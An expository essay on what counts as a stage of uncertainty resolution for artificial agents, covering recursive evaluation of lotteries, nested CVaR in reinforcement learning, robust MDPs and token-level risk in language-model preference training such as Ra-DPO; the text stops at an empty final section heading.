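# What counts as a stage of uncertainty resolution for an artificial agent

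## Stages of uncertainty and recursive evaluation

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. The standard rule, expected utility, ranks gambles by their final outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes, so it makes no difference whether the agent learns the result all at once or in steps. Several rival rules lack this property. An agent that follows one of them can still keep to its plans if it values a gamble stage by stage, but the value then depends on how the stages are divided. A *stage* is a point at which some uncertainty resolves and the agent applies its evaluation again. A *staging* is a division of the whole resolution of uncertainty into ordered stages, and *re-staging* replaces one such division with another without changing the probabilities of the final outcomes. The economists who built the theory wrote about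 people, such as investors, players of games and students waiting for exam grades. It is much less clear what the stages are for software that chooses actions.

### Lotteries and broken plans

A *lottery* is a list of possible prizes with a probability attached to each. In a *compound lottery*, the prizes may themselves be lotteries, as when a coin toss decides which of two raffle tickets someone gets. Multiplying the probabilities along each path turns a compound lottery into a one-stage lottery over the same final prizes. An agent that regards the two as equally good satisfies *reduction*. Reduction is an assumption, though people who know a little probability theory make it without noticing. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) recall in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected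 utility theory its modern foundation, suspected that reduction was the critical assumption and hoped that somebody would find a way to relax it.

The *certainty equivalent* of a lottery is the sure amount that an agent values exactly as much as the lottery. Someone who would trade a fair coin toss between 0 and 10 for a sure 4, but for nothing less, has a certainty equivalent of 4. Different rules for valuing lotteries give different certainty equivalents. One simple rule, used in the examples here, is the *worst-half average*, which is the mean outcome over the worst 50 per cent of the probability distribution. In finance this is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at 50 per cent. By this rule the coin toss between 0 and 10 is worth 0. Dekel and colleagues use an equivalent rule in one of their examples, written as a doubling of the weight on the lower half of the distribution.

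To calculate *expected utility*, the agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each prize, multiplies each utility by the probability of its prize, and adds the results. Only the utilities can make the agent cautious. If going from 0 to 5 adds more utility than going from 5 to 10, the agent prefers a sure 5 to a coin toss between 0 and 10. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so doubling the chance of a prize doubles its contribution to the total.

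That straight line corresponds to the *independence axiom*, which requires an agent who prefers lottery A to lottery B to keep that preference when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third lottery. People often violate this. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) uses a well-known example from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which 80 per cent of 95 subjects preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. More than half of the subjects switched, although the second pair is the first pair mixed with a three-quarters chance of nothing.

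The worst-half average also violates independence, which can lead an agent to abandon its own plan. Suppose a fair coin toss pays 3 on tails, while heads gives the agent a choice between a sure 0.5 and a second toss that pays 2 on heads and nothing on tails. Before the first toss, an agent that uses reduction compares two plans. Gambling after heads yields 0 with probability one quarter, 2 with probability one quarter and 3 with probability one half, so its worst half averages 1. Taking the sure amount after heads has a worst-half average of 0.5, so the agent plans to gamble. If the first toss comes up heads, the agent then compares the sure 0.5 with a toss whose worst half averages 0, and it takes the 0.5, even though its plan already accounted for heads.

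This is a failure of *dynamic consistency*, the requirement that later choices carry out the plan that the agent judged best at the start. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, restate a result by the economist Peter Hammond that shows how general the problem is. An agent must maximise expected utility if it meets two conditions. First, its choices in every decision tree fit a single continuous ranking of final lotteries, one that always favours better prizes. Second, it satisfies *consequentialism*, which means that its choice at any point in the tree depends only on what lies ahead and not on what might have happened elsewhere.

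One response is to reject consequentialism, as Mark Machina did. He argued that a risk the agent has borne, even one that came to nothing, is something it has already consumed, and may properly affect what it does next. Gul and Lantto find this argument quite compelling. On this view, the agent in the coin problem gambles after heads because it might have had 3. Another response is to accept that preferences shift. Chew and Epstein (1990), in *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework*, let an agent's later preferences diverge from its plans. If the agent cannot bind itself, they treat its choices at different times as moves by different players in a game, so its behaviour is consistent even though its preferences are not. Hill (2020) disputes the terms of the problem, arguing that standard treatments have misformalised dynamic consistency and that the conflict with non-expected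 utility disappears once the principle is stated properly.

Hammond's whole argument, however, depends on reduction. It treats a decision tree as a way of choosing one final lottery from several, which makes sense only if nothing about the tree matters except the final probabilities. Giving up that assumption is another way to avoid Hammond's conclusion.

### Dropping reduction

According to Uzi Segal's *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (1990), reduction, continuity and a principle he calls compound independence together imply expected utility, but either reduction or compound independence alone is compatible with any preferences over simple lotteries. An agent can therefore satisfy compound independence and keep an unorthodox rule for one-stage gambles, such as the worst-half average, so long as it stops multiplying probabilities across stages.

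Dillenberger replaces reduction with two of Segal's assumptions. Under *recursivity*, an agent that prefers the one-stage lottery p to the one-stage lottery q also prefers any compound lottery with p on one of its branches to the same compound lottery with q on that branch. Under *time neutrality*, the agent does not care when uncertainty resolves, as long as all of it resolves in a single stage. For example, a lottery is worth the same to the agent whether it resolves entirely today or entirely tomorrow.

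From these, together with continuity and a preference for more over less, Segal derived a procedure. Write V for the agent's rule for valuing one-stage lotteries and c(p) for the certainty equivalent that V gives to lottery p. Let Q be a compound lottery that leads to p₁ with probability Q₁, to p₂ with probability Q₂, and so on. Then

V(Q) = V(c(p₁) with probability Q₁; c(p₂) with probability Q₂; …)

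In *recursive evaluation*, also known as folding back, the agent starts at the last stage and uses a rule V to replace each lottery there with the sure amount it considers equivalent. It then applies V to the simpler lottery that remains, repeating the step if there are more stages. V is the only rule used, and it depends only on the agent's attitude to one-stage gambles.

In the coin problem, recursive evaluation makes the second toss worth 0 after heads and the sure amount worth 0.5, so the agent will take the sure amount. Folding back, the plan to gamble is a toss between 0 and 3, worth 0, and the plan to take the 0.5 is a toss between 0.5 and 3, worth 0.5. The agent now prefers the second plan from the outset and sticks to it. The repair works because it derives the first-stage preferences from the second-stage ones. Machina's proposal, as Dekel and colleagues observe, does the reverse.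 The drawback of the repair is that the plan to gamble, which seemed to be worth 1 under reduction, is now worth 0, and the agent will not choose it even if it can commit to it in advance.

An older model, published by David Kreps and Evan Porteus in 1978, also works backwards through the stages but does not impose time neutrality. Its criterion, which *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) describes as a generalisation of expected utility, takes account of preferences about when uncertainty is resolved. *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014) illustrates it with a person whose consumption is fixed for periods 0 and 1, after which a coin toss determines whether it stays high or low for ever. Segal's agent does not care whether the coin is tossed in period 1 or period 2, since there is one toss and one stage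 either way. A Kreps–Porteus agent may well care, although knowing earlier gives it no evident help in planning.

The preference can be very strong. With parameter values common in one branch of finance, Epstein and colleagues calculate that such an agent would give up between 23 and 31 per cent of its consumption, now and in every later period, to have all risk resolved next month. They offer the figure partly as a reason to doubt the parameters. This trade would replace a long series of stages with one and also resolve almost all of the risk earlier, so it changes both the number of stages and their timing. Dillenberger assumes time neutrality to separate these two effects. His example of someone who cares about both is an anxious student who wants the final exam grade as soon as possible but would rather wait for it than hear the marks question by question.

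### Two coins

Stages have an effect even in a gamble with no choices. Two fair coins each pay 1 for heads and nothing for tails, so the total is 0 or 2 with probability one quarter each, and 1 with probability one half. The agent evaluates gambles by their worst-half average.

If the agent sees both coins together, there is one stage. The worst half of the distribution is the quarter of cases where the total is 0 and half of the cases where the total is 1, so the gamble is worth 0.5.

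Now suppose the agent sees one coin and then the other. If the first coin shows heads, the total will be 1 or 2 with equal chances, and the worst half of that is 1. If the first coin shows tails, the total will be 0 or 1, and the worst half is 0. At the start, the agent therefore faces an even chance of 1 or 0, and the worst half of that is 0, so the gamble is now worth 0. The coins and payments are unchanged, and an agent that maximised expected winnings would value the gamble at 1 in both cases.

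A value of zero is strange for a gamble that cannot lose and pays out three times in four. This is partly because the rule is not strictly monotone, so raising a prize in the better half of the outcomes may leave the value unchanged. Dekel and colleagues acknowledge this about their version and say they chose it for simplicity. But the two stagings still differ in value under a strictly monotone rule. Suppose the agent values a lottery halfway between its mean and its worst-half average, so that every improvement raises the value. The coins are then worth 0.75 when seen together. When they are seen in turn, the agent values the gamble at 1.25 after heads and 0.25 after tails, and folding back gives 0.5.

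### What the agent knows, and when

A *filtration* is the mathematical record of what an agent knows at each stage. The two coins allow four possible worlds: heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails. At the start, the agent cannot tell any of them apart. If it sees the coins one at a time, it can separate the worlds that begin with heads from those that begin with tails after the first coin, and all four after the second. The filtration is this sequence of partitions, each at least as fine as the one before. If the agent sees both coins together, the middle partition is missing. Given the filtration and the probabilities, recursive evaluation is mechanical.

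The economic models take the filtration as given. Dillenberger starts with preferences over compound lotteries, which already include the stages, and explicitly sets aside why people are sensitive to how uncertainty resolves. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, impose their consistency conditions only on the decision tree at hand, and they allow a strategy's value to change if the same events come in a different order. This is reasonable enough when the tree is a production decision followed by a marketing decision, as in their main example, where the firm observes its unit costs before deciding how to sell.

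But changes to a tree can alter quite different things. The two-coin example helps to separate them, and three labels will be useful later.

*Delay* means that the same information arrives later. For example, the agent sees both coins on Tuesday instead of Monday. Delay doesn't matter to Segal's agent, because that agent is time neutral, but it can matter to Kreps and Porteus's agent.

*Chunking* means that the information reaches the agent in different groupings. The coins may land one after the other in both cases, but in one case somebody keeps the first result covered until the second coin lands. Dillenberger describes an experiment by Bellemare and colleagues that did roughly this to human investors. Each subject chose in advance a single amount to invest in each of three periods. One group heard the outcome after every draw, while the other heard only the final yield. The group with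 more frequent reports invested significantly less. In practice, chunking tends to add some delay, since the agent learns the first result later.

*Re-description* changes only how the tree is drawn. Suppose the two coins lie under one cup, and the agent sees both at the same instant when the cup is lifted. One analyst draws a single chance node with three branches, while another draws a node for the left coin followed by a node for the right. The agent learns the same thing at the same moment in both cases, but if it folds back whatever tree it receives, it will report 0.5 for the first drawing and 0 for the second.

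The order of the nodes can also affect a gamble's value. For example, one of the coins could be replaced with a spinner that stops on red a quarter of the time and on blue otherwise. Heads with red pays 0, heads with blue pays 2, tails with red pays 2 and tails with blue pays 1. By the worst-half average, this gamble is worth 0.75 as a single node, 1 with the coin drawn first, and 0.5 with the spinner drawn first. So splitting a gamble into stages can either raise or lower its value.

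Dekel and colleagues found a version of this in game theory. Two players choose independently, possibly by randomising, and neither sees the other's choice. Each player may still think of herself as moving first, before the opponent randomises, or second, after the opponent has done so. Under recursive evaluation, the same strategy can have different values under these two perceptions, even though the rules of the game and what each player knows are the same. An equilibrium (a pair of strategies, each a best reply to the other) always exists if both players see themselves as moving first, but may not exist if both see themselves as moving second.

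Requiring the tree to match the filtration solves the problem of re-description only where there is a fact about what the filtration is. In the investment experiment there was one, because the experimenters decided when to send the reports. For a machine, the filtration is less clear. A machine may receive a camera image as one block of data or as a million separate pixel values, on a clock that somebody set for other reasons. It may produce its output one fragment of text at a time, or work out on Tuesday the answer to a sum whose terms it had on Monday. Its designer could avoid stages by having it rank whole policies by their overall distribution of outcomes. But if it evaluates recursively, its valuations will depend on a filtration, and something has to determine which of these events mark the stages.

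## Sensor readings and time steps as stages

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Its standard models divide an agent's life into cycles, and in each cycle the agent takes an action and receives an input. Researchers adopted the cycle as a model of interaction, and they seldom discuss whether it is also the right unit for valuing gambles. But anyone who adds a stage-sensitive rule to one of these models is in effect treating each cycle as a stage.

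### The cycle of action and input

The usual model is the *Markov decision process*. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, and a probability distribution over the next state for every pair of state and action. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. By time t the agent has observed a history of alternating states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_t. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each possible history an action or a probability distribution over actions.

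Theories of general agents often drop the Markov assumption. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, sends actions to an unknown environment and receives percepts, each consisting of an observation and usually a reward. It also has a history, which grows by one action and one percept per cycle. This history gives a filtration in which the agent can distinguish two possible worlds after t cycles if and only if their first t cycles differ.

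One can make a strong case for using these cycles as stages. Data passes between an agent and its environment at definite times, so an engineer can log every exchange, and another engineer will recover the same sequence from the log. Cycles also coincide with the points at which the agent can act. Dynamic consistency is at stake only at these points, because an agent can abandon a plan only when it has a choice. Finally, cycles make it possible to compute good policies by *dynamic programming*, which solves a long problem by working backward one step at a time.

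### Recursion with an expectation and with a risk measure

Write v(s) for the value of being in state s and following a given policy from there. If the agent cares about expected reward, then

v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

where r is the reward from the next transition, s′ is the state it leads to, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This is the *Bellman recursion*. It saves an enormous amount of work. With ten states, five actions and twenty steps there are about 10³⁴ possible sequences of states and actions, but the recursion only has to handle ten values at each step.

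As with any expected value, the staging makes no difference here, as long as the policy and the rewards stay the same. To make the agent cautious, one replaces the expectation E with a risk measure ρ:

v(s) = ρ(r + γ v(s′))

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) lists the expectation, conditional value at risk (CVaR) and the worst case as possible choices for the risk measure ρ. Applying ρ at every cycle gives a *nested risk measure*, because each ρ applies to a quantity that already contains the next cycle's ρ. This is the recursive evaluation of compound lotteries, with rewards added at each cycle.

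*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that a nested value, like other recursive values, can depend on the order in which rewards accrue. Nesting also does not quite guarantee dynamic consistency. Shapiro and Ugurlu (2018), in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs*, give a counterexample that depends on ties. In outline, an agent must buy one or two units of something, at a price of 1 or 4 depending on a coin toss, and it judges plans by their worst-case cost. The lowest possible worst-case cost is 4, from buying one unit at the high price. A plan to buy one unit if the price is high and two if it is low has the same worst case, so it counts as optimal at the start. If the price turns out to be low, however, the plan costs 2, when buying one unit would cost 1. The same example works for nested CVaR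 at any level below 50 per cent.

This problem is limited, because an agent that works backwards and picks the best action at every point never adopts the wasteful plan. According to *Beyond CVaR* (2025), giving some weight to the mean makes the measure strictly monotone, which removes the problem.

### Fixed, precommitted and nested CVaR

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, compare three ways to apply CVaR over a series of cycles. They are interested in how people and animals plan. They write α for the share of outcomes, counted from the worst, that the agent averages, so the worst-half average has α = 0.5. In their main example α is 0.1, so the agent averages the worst tenth.

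Under *fixed* CVaR, the agent recalculates in every cycle the average of the worst tenth of the whole distribution of future outcomes. Gagne and Dayan take this approach from distributional reinforcement learning, in which agents learn the full distribution of their future rewards. Under *precommitted* CVaR, the agent calculates this average only once, at the start, and keeps to the resulting plan. *Nested* CVaR is the recursion above with CVaR as ρ.

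In the example, the agent starts in state A. Going left always loses 4. Going right yields 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B, where the agent chooses again. At B, going right yields 0, while going left yields 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1.

From A, going right and then right again gives 0 with probability 0.1 and 2 with probability 0.9, so the worst tenth averages 0. Going right and then left gives −2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.09 and 2 with probability 0.9. The worst tenth consists of the first two outcomes and averages (0.01 × −2 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.7. An agent with fixed CVaR therefore plans to go left if it reaches B. But when it recalculates at B, the worst tenth averages −2 for going left and 0 for going right, so it goes right instead.

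The precommitted agent goes left at B as planned. One way to implement this is to raise α from 0.1 to 1 at B. Every outcome that can follow B was in the worst tenth as seen from A, so at B the agent should average over all of them. The nested agent starts its calculation at B, where it prefers to go right, and carries the resulting value of 0 back to A. It plans to go right twice and follows that plan.

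Gagne and Dayan then add a remote danger. Whatever the agent does at B, it now has a 10 per cent chance of landing in state D. From D, it has a 10 per cent chance of moving to state E and otherwise gets 0. At E, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing 5 and otherwise gets 0. From A, the chance of this loss is only 1 in 10,000 if the agent goes right.

The nested agent works back from the end. At E, the worst tenth of outcomes is a loss of 5, so E is worth −5. At D, the worst tenth consists entirely of moving to E, so D is also worth −5. The same reasoning gives −5 for B and for going right from A. Going left is worth −4, so the agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5. The other two agents look ahead from A, and for them the remote loss lowers the average of the worst tenth by only 0.005.

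Gagne and Dayan chose numbers that make each bad branch fill the tail exactly, but the result also depends on the stages. Suppose the sensors report nothing between the choice at B and the final outcome, so the agent passes through D and E without knowing it. Going right at B then gives 0 with probability 0.999 and −5 with probability 0.001, and its worst tenth averages −0.05. Going right from A is also worth −0.05, and the nested agent now goes right. It had no decision to make at D or E, so reports there could not have helped it act differently.

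In a second simulation, an agent crosses a grid, gaining 3 if it leaves on the right, losing 2 if it leaves on the left, and losing 15 if it falls off the bottom. Moving right carries twice the risk of slipping downwards. With α at 0.18, the precommitted agent heads for the goal from every square, the fixed agent sets out for the goal but turns back if it slips, and the nested agent quits at once. These are predictions, and there is no evidence yet about which rule people follow. Gagne and Dayan also fitted CVaR to the choices of 792 people in a simpler two-step task, but all three versions gave equivalent results there.

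The precommitted agent can act in every cycle without revaluing its prospects each time, but its policy is harder to compute. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that the recursion Gagne and Dayan drew on for this agent can produce suboptimal policies. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failures to errors in how the recursion evaluates the policy it returns. They also construct a decision process in which no single policy is best for every initial α. Other methods work if the agent tracks an extra variable alongside the state. The computational argument therefore supports treating cycles as steps of a calculation more strongly than it supports making a fresh valuation in each cycle.

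### Rectangular sets of models

An agent may also be cautious because it does not know the probabilities. It can keep a set of probability models and judge each plan by the model that is worst for that plan. This is closely related to CVaR, because the average of the worst tenth of outcomes equals the lowest mean that any model can give if a model may multiply the probability of each outcome by at most ten. A nested agent allows the factor of ten at every stage. Four chance events separate state A from the loss of 5, so the probability of that loss can grow from 1 in 10,000 to certainty. Without the reports at D and E, there are only two stages, so the maximum factor is 100. The probability then rises to 1 in 100, which gives the value of −0.05 found above.

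Suppose an agent will soon learn which cell of a partition contains the true world. Its set of models is *rectangular* with respect to that partition if it contains every model that can be made by taking the probabilities of the cells from one model in the set and the probabilities within each cell from any others in the set. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proved in 2003 that a worst-case agent that updates each model by Bayes' rule is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular (recounted in Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020, *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*).

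Bastianello and colleagues illustrate the role of the partition with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or green in unknown proportions. One bet pays 10 if the ball drawn is red, and another pays 10 if it is blue or green. Under every model, the first bet has a one-third chance of winning and the second a two-thirds chance, so the second is better.

An added stage could let the agent learn whether the ball is green. If it is not green, the probability of red is between one third and 1, depending on the model. The bet on red then has a worst-case chance of winning of one third and the other bet has a worst-case chance of 0, so the agent prefers the bet on red. To restore consistency, Bastianello and colleagues enlarge the set of models until it is rectangular. One of the new models gives red a probability of one ninth, although the agent knows that a third of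 the balls are red. With the enlarged set, the agent prefers the bet on red from the beginning.

The original set is already rectangular if the first report instead reveals whether the ball is red. Every model assigns red the same probability, and the rest can be split between blue and green in any way, so mixing the models produces none outside the set. Whether a set of models is rectangular therefore depends on the filtration. Researchers disagree about whether the reversal is acceptable. Bastianello and colleagues regard it as a proper response to an information structure that makes the situation more ambiguous. They quote an opposing view from Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, who would require dynamic consistency only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect.

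In a *robust* Markov decision process, the agent has a set of possible transition probabilities and maximises its worst-case return. Researchers usually define rectangularity in these models by state, or by state-action pair, so that the worst-case probabilities can be chosen separately for each one. A warehouse robot might know that the floor is equally slippery in every aisle without knowing how slippery it is. A rectangular set can't represent that knowledge, because it also includes cases where one aisle is dry and the next is wet.

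Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the two rectangular forms are the only ones compatible with dynamic programming in full generality. When rewards do not depend on the next state, some other sets also work, but a rectangular set then gives the same answers. If the uncertainty set is unrestricted, even finding the worst-case value of a given policy can be computationally intractable.

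The cycle also leaves open the order of some events within a step. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust decision processes, explains the two forms of rectangular uncertainty set by imagining nature as an opponent that picks the transition probabilities. If the set is rectangular over state-action pairs, nature sees the agent's action before picking, but if it is rectangular only over states, nature has to pick first. This order can change the value when the agent randomises its action, and we can't tell which order is right from a log of states and actions.

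### Valuing whole histories

The recursions so far rely on a reward in each cycle. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that assign a utility to an entire history of interaction. AIXI predicts with a weighted mixture of programs, some of which stop predicting after a finite number of cycles. As a result, a history might have probability 0.4 while all of its continuations together have probability 0.3. Earlier work often interpreted the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next. The mixture then stands for the set of all probability models that distribute the missing 0.1 among the continuations.

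To value histories under this interpretation, they use the *Choquet integral*. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the mixture assigns to getting a utility of at least b. If no probability is missing, this is the ordinary expected utility. If some is missing, the integral equals the lowest expected utility that any model in the set gives, provided u is bounded.

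Wyeth and Hutter prove that this recovers the standard recursive value when the utility is the discounted sum of rewards and the rewards come from a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0. This is because the worst thing that can follow the end of a program's predictions is a reward of 0 forever, which gives the same total as death.

If the lowest possible reward is not 0, the recursive value and the Choquet integral can rank actions differently. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but ends the interaction half the time, before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. By the recursive value, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. But the lowest possible reward here is 1, so under the Choquet integral, the worst continuation after the interaction ends still pays 1 in every cycle. This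 raises the value of always taking action 2 to 4/3, while always taking action 1 is still worth 1.

A general utility function cannot always be handled by a recursion of reward plus later value, because the utility of a history need not split into one part for this cycle and another for the rest. Wyeth and Hutter instead define the value directly as an integral over histories. They show that an optimal policy exists if the utility is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference to it. A policy that maximises the Choquet value at the start stays optimal later, except with probability zero. After seeing part of a history, the agent can maximise the same integral over the histories that begin with that part, with its past actions held fixed.

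The widest class of agents considered assigns separate utilities to histories that end. The Choquet integral cannot represent all of these agents, but each still maximises an ordinary expected utility over finite and infinite histories. In both versions, cycles determine when the agent acts and where predictions can run out. The agent stays consistent without replacing its future with a certainty equivalent in each cycle.

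### Frame rates, buffers and long actions

If each cycle counts as a stage, the stages in a real machine depend on its frame rate. Designers have good reasons to adjust that rate that have nothing to do with attitudes to risk. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan and Bhatt, 2021) describes how designers often have an agent sense its surroundings only once every d steps. On many Atari games, agents learn much better policies with d above 1, and sometimes with d as high as 180. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) considers an agent that receives 50 observations a second instead of 10. Faster reactions should only help in principle, but standard methods perform worse as the steps get shorter.

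For a nested agent, the adjustment also changes the value of a fixed policy. In a companion paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), Gagne and Dayan describe a chain of four states, each of which pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 1 with probability 0.1. An agent with α = 0.1 that reads the four results one at a time values each at −1 and the chain at −4. It values the chain at −0.4 if it reads the results in two pairs, and at about 0.88 if it reads all four together.

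Slower readings can also make the agent more cautious. Gagne and Dayan consider a reward of 1 that the agent receives only if it survives a series of steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of death. With α at 0.1, two such steps are worth 0.25 if the agent observes them separately. If it observes them as one step, the chance of death is 9.75 per cent, so death makes up almost all of the worst tenth of outcomes and the value drops to 0.025. Once the frame rate is set, the interface determines what the agent knows and when, but an engineer usually chooses that rate.

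The cycle itself can be hard to identify when an agent has several sensors. A robot might have a camera that delivers thirty images a second and a touch sensor that reports only on contact. If the robot can respond to each signal as it arrives, the arrival times define the stages. Its designer may instead find it easier to collect the latest readings into a snapshot ten times a second, in which case the snapshots are the stages. Two signals may also arrive so close together that their order depends on which device the software checks first. The interface then gives no reason to prefer either order, but a nested agent's value would depend on that arbitrary programming choice. In the earlier example of the coin and the spinner, drawing one before the other changed the value from 0.5 to 1.

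Inputs can also wait in a buffer, an area of memory that holds them until the program reads them. An agent cannot base an action on a message it has not read, so the definition of a policy supports dating stages by when inputs are read rather than when they arrive. But the stages then depend on how an engineer wrote the loop that reads the inputs. Suppose the buffer holds the four results from Gagne and Dayan's chain. If the program reads them one at a time, they are worth −4 before the first reading, and if it reads them all at once, they are worth 0.88. The interface gives clearer guidance when the program reads all four at once and then passes them one by one to the routine that calculates values. The agent received one input, so treating it as four stages would only redescribe it.

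Long actions can separate readings from choices, which the case for the cycle treated as occurring together. In the frame-skipping that Kalyanakrishnan and Bhatt analyse, the agent repeats one action for d steps and ignores the state in between, so each choice still comes with one reading. But if a robot arm takes two seconds to complete a movement that it cannot interrupt, and its sensors report 50 times a second, it receives a hundred readings for one choice. The hardware determines when the robot can choose, but not whether readings that arrive without a choice are stages. The nested agent's sure loss of 4 depends on whether they are, because the agent had nothing to decide at D or E. If only choices create stages, the agent goes right and risks the remote loss.

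Counting only choices as stages has an odd consequence of its own. If an engineer adds an emergency stop that the robot could use after any reading, the movement gains up to a hundred stages, and its nested value may change even if the robot would never use the stop.

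## Tokens as stages

A language model acts in much smaller steps than a robot. It writes text in *tokens*, short strings such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a *tokenizer* cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, and it builds a response by drawing one token at a time (*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, 2026). Each draw is a random event that a log can record, and the model can change course after it. As stages, tokens therefore seem to have the same advantages as cycles of action and input.

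### Token steps in training

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines a Markov decision process for writing text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the text with that token appended. The main alternative, which *CPGD* (2025) describes alongside it, treats the whole response as a single action.

Developers often mix the two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare complete responses, and a reward model learns from the comparisons to score complete responses. The optimisation then runs token by token, which Rafailov and colleagues call "an interesting contradiction". One reason to use tokens is credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a response contributed to its score. This reason is unrelated to risk, and the choice of unit makes no difference to expected reward. *ArCHer* (2024)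 constructs a token-level process in which any policy has the same value as in the original process, where each step is a whole utterance.

### A risk measure at every token

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, apply a nested risk measure token by token. Their method, Ra-DPO, builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses that people have ranked, without a separate reward model. The risk that concerns them is that a model will lose some of its ability to reason as training makes it drift from its *reference model*, the version it started from.

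Write x for the text so far, a for the next token and xa for the text with that token added. Leaving out the discount factor, their recursion is

Q(x, a) = R(x, a) + Φ(V(xa))

V(x) = the average of Q(x, a) over the model's choice of a

where R is the reward for a token and Φ is a risk measure such as CVaR. If Φ is the expectation, this is the Bellman recursion.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for preferring tokens to whole responses. First, models produce text sequentially, which response-level methods do not account for. Second, a nested measure allows a policy that depends only on the current state, while a measure applied once to the total may require a policy that depends on the history. The second reason matters little here, because the state already contains the history. A language model conditions on all the text so far under either measure.

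They also say that one obstacle to computing the recursion is that nested measures are not *law-invariant*, meaning that their values depend on more than the distribution of totals.

A better practical argument for treating tokens as stages is that a program can calculate the risk at each position exactly, because it can read the model's probability for every possible next token. It has to estimate the risk for whole responses from a sample.

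People's rankings apply only to complete responses, so Zhang and colleagues cannot train on the recursion directly. They rewrite it in terms of the model's probabilities, and their loss gives each response a *sequential risk ratio*:

D = Σₜ Φ( log [π_ref(z | xₜ) / π(z | xₜ)] )

Here xₜ is the text before position t, π_ref and π are the next-token probabilities of the reference model and the trained model, and z is a token drawn at random from the reference model. At each position, Φ summarises how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. The loss adds these amounts up, and the risk at one position does not affect the calculation at any other. Replacing Φ with an expectation turns D into the sequential KL divergence, a standard measure of drift used in TDPO, an earlier token-level method. Training pushes D down on the rejected response relative to the preferred one. A second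 version, Ra-DPO₂, changes the model only through the rejected response's D.

### What the experiments compare

Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on IMDb film reviews. They also trained two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic HH, which contains 170,000 dialogues that each end in a ranked pair of responses. They measured drift as sequential KL divergence, and reward accuracy as how well the trained model's implied rewards agree with the human rankings. On IMDb, Ra-DPO matched or beat TDPO's accuracy with less drift. On Anthropic HH, they report that Ra-DPO₂ almost always had higher accuracy and less drift. When they repeated one comparison with three random seeds, Ra-DPO's accuracy was only comparable to the baseline's, though steadier, and drift remained low.

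They then tested the models trained on Anthropic HH on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another model judges pairs of responses. After a correction for length, Ra-DPO₂ won 55.7 per cent of comparisons and Ra-DPO₁ won 53.9. The two versions of TDPO won 53.0 and 52.2, PPO (a reinforcement learning method) 51.9, KTO (a method based on prospect theory) 50.2, and DPO 44.7. The opponent appears to have been a GPT-4 model and the judge an open model with 12 billion parameters. A judge that prefers models this small to GPT-4 about half the time is probably not good at telling better responses from worse ones, so the order of the methods is more informative than the percentages.

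The evidence on drift is narrower than it looks. The risk term and the KL divergence depend on the same log ratios, so penalising one should usually lower the other. Zhang and colleagues also warn that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective against harmful or toxic text, since they designed it to limit drift.

None of the experiments tests the choice of stage. TDPO uses the same tokens as Ra-DPO but a different measure, and DPO has no token-level penalty. Testing the choice would mean keeping Φ fixed and either applying it to words, sentences or whole responses, or retraining with a different tokenizer. Zhang and colleagues criticise RA-RLHF, a response-level method, for ignoring the sequence of tokens, but they do not use it as a baseline.

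### Risk over whole responses

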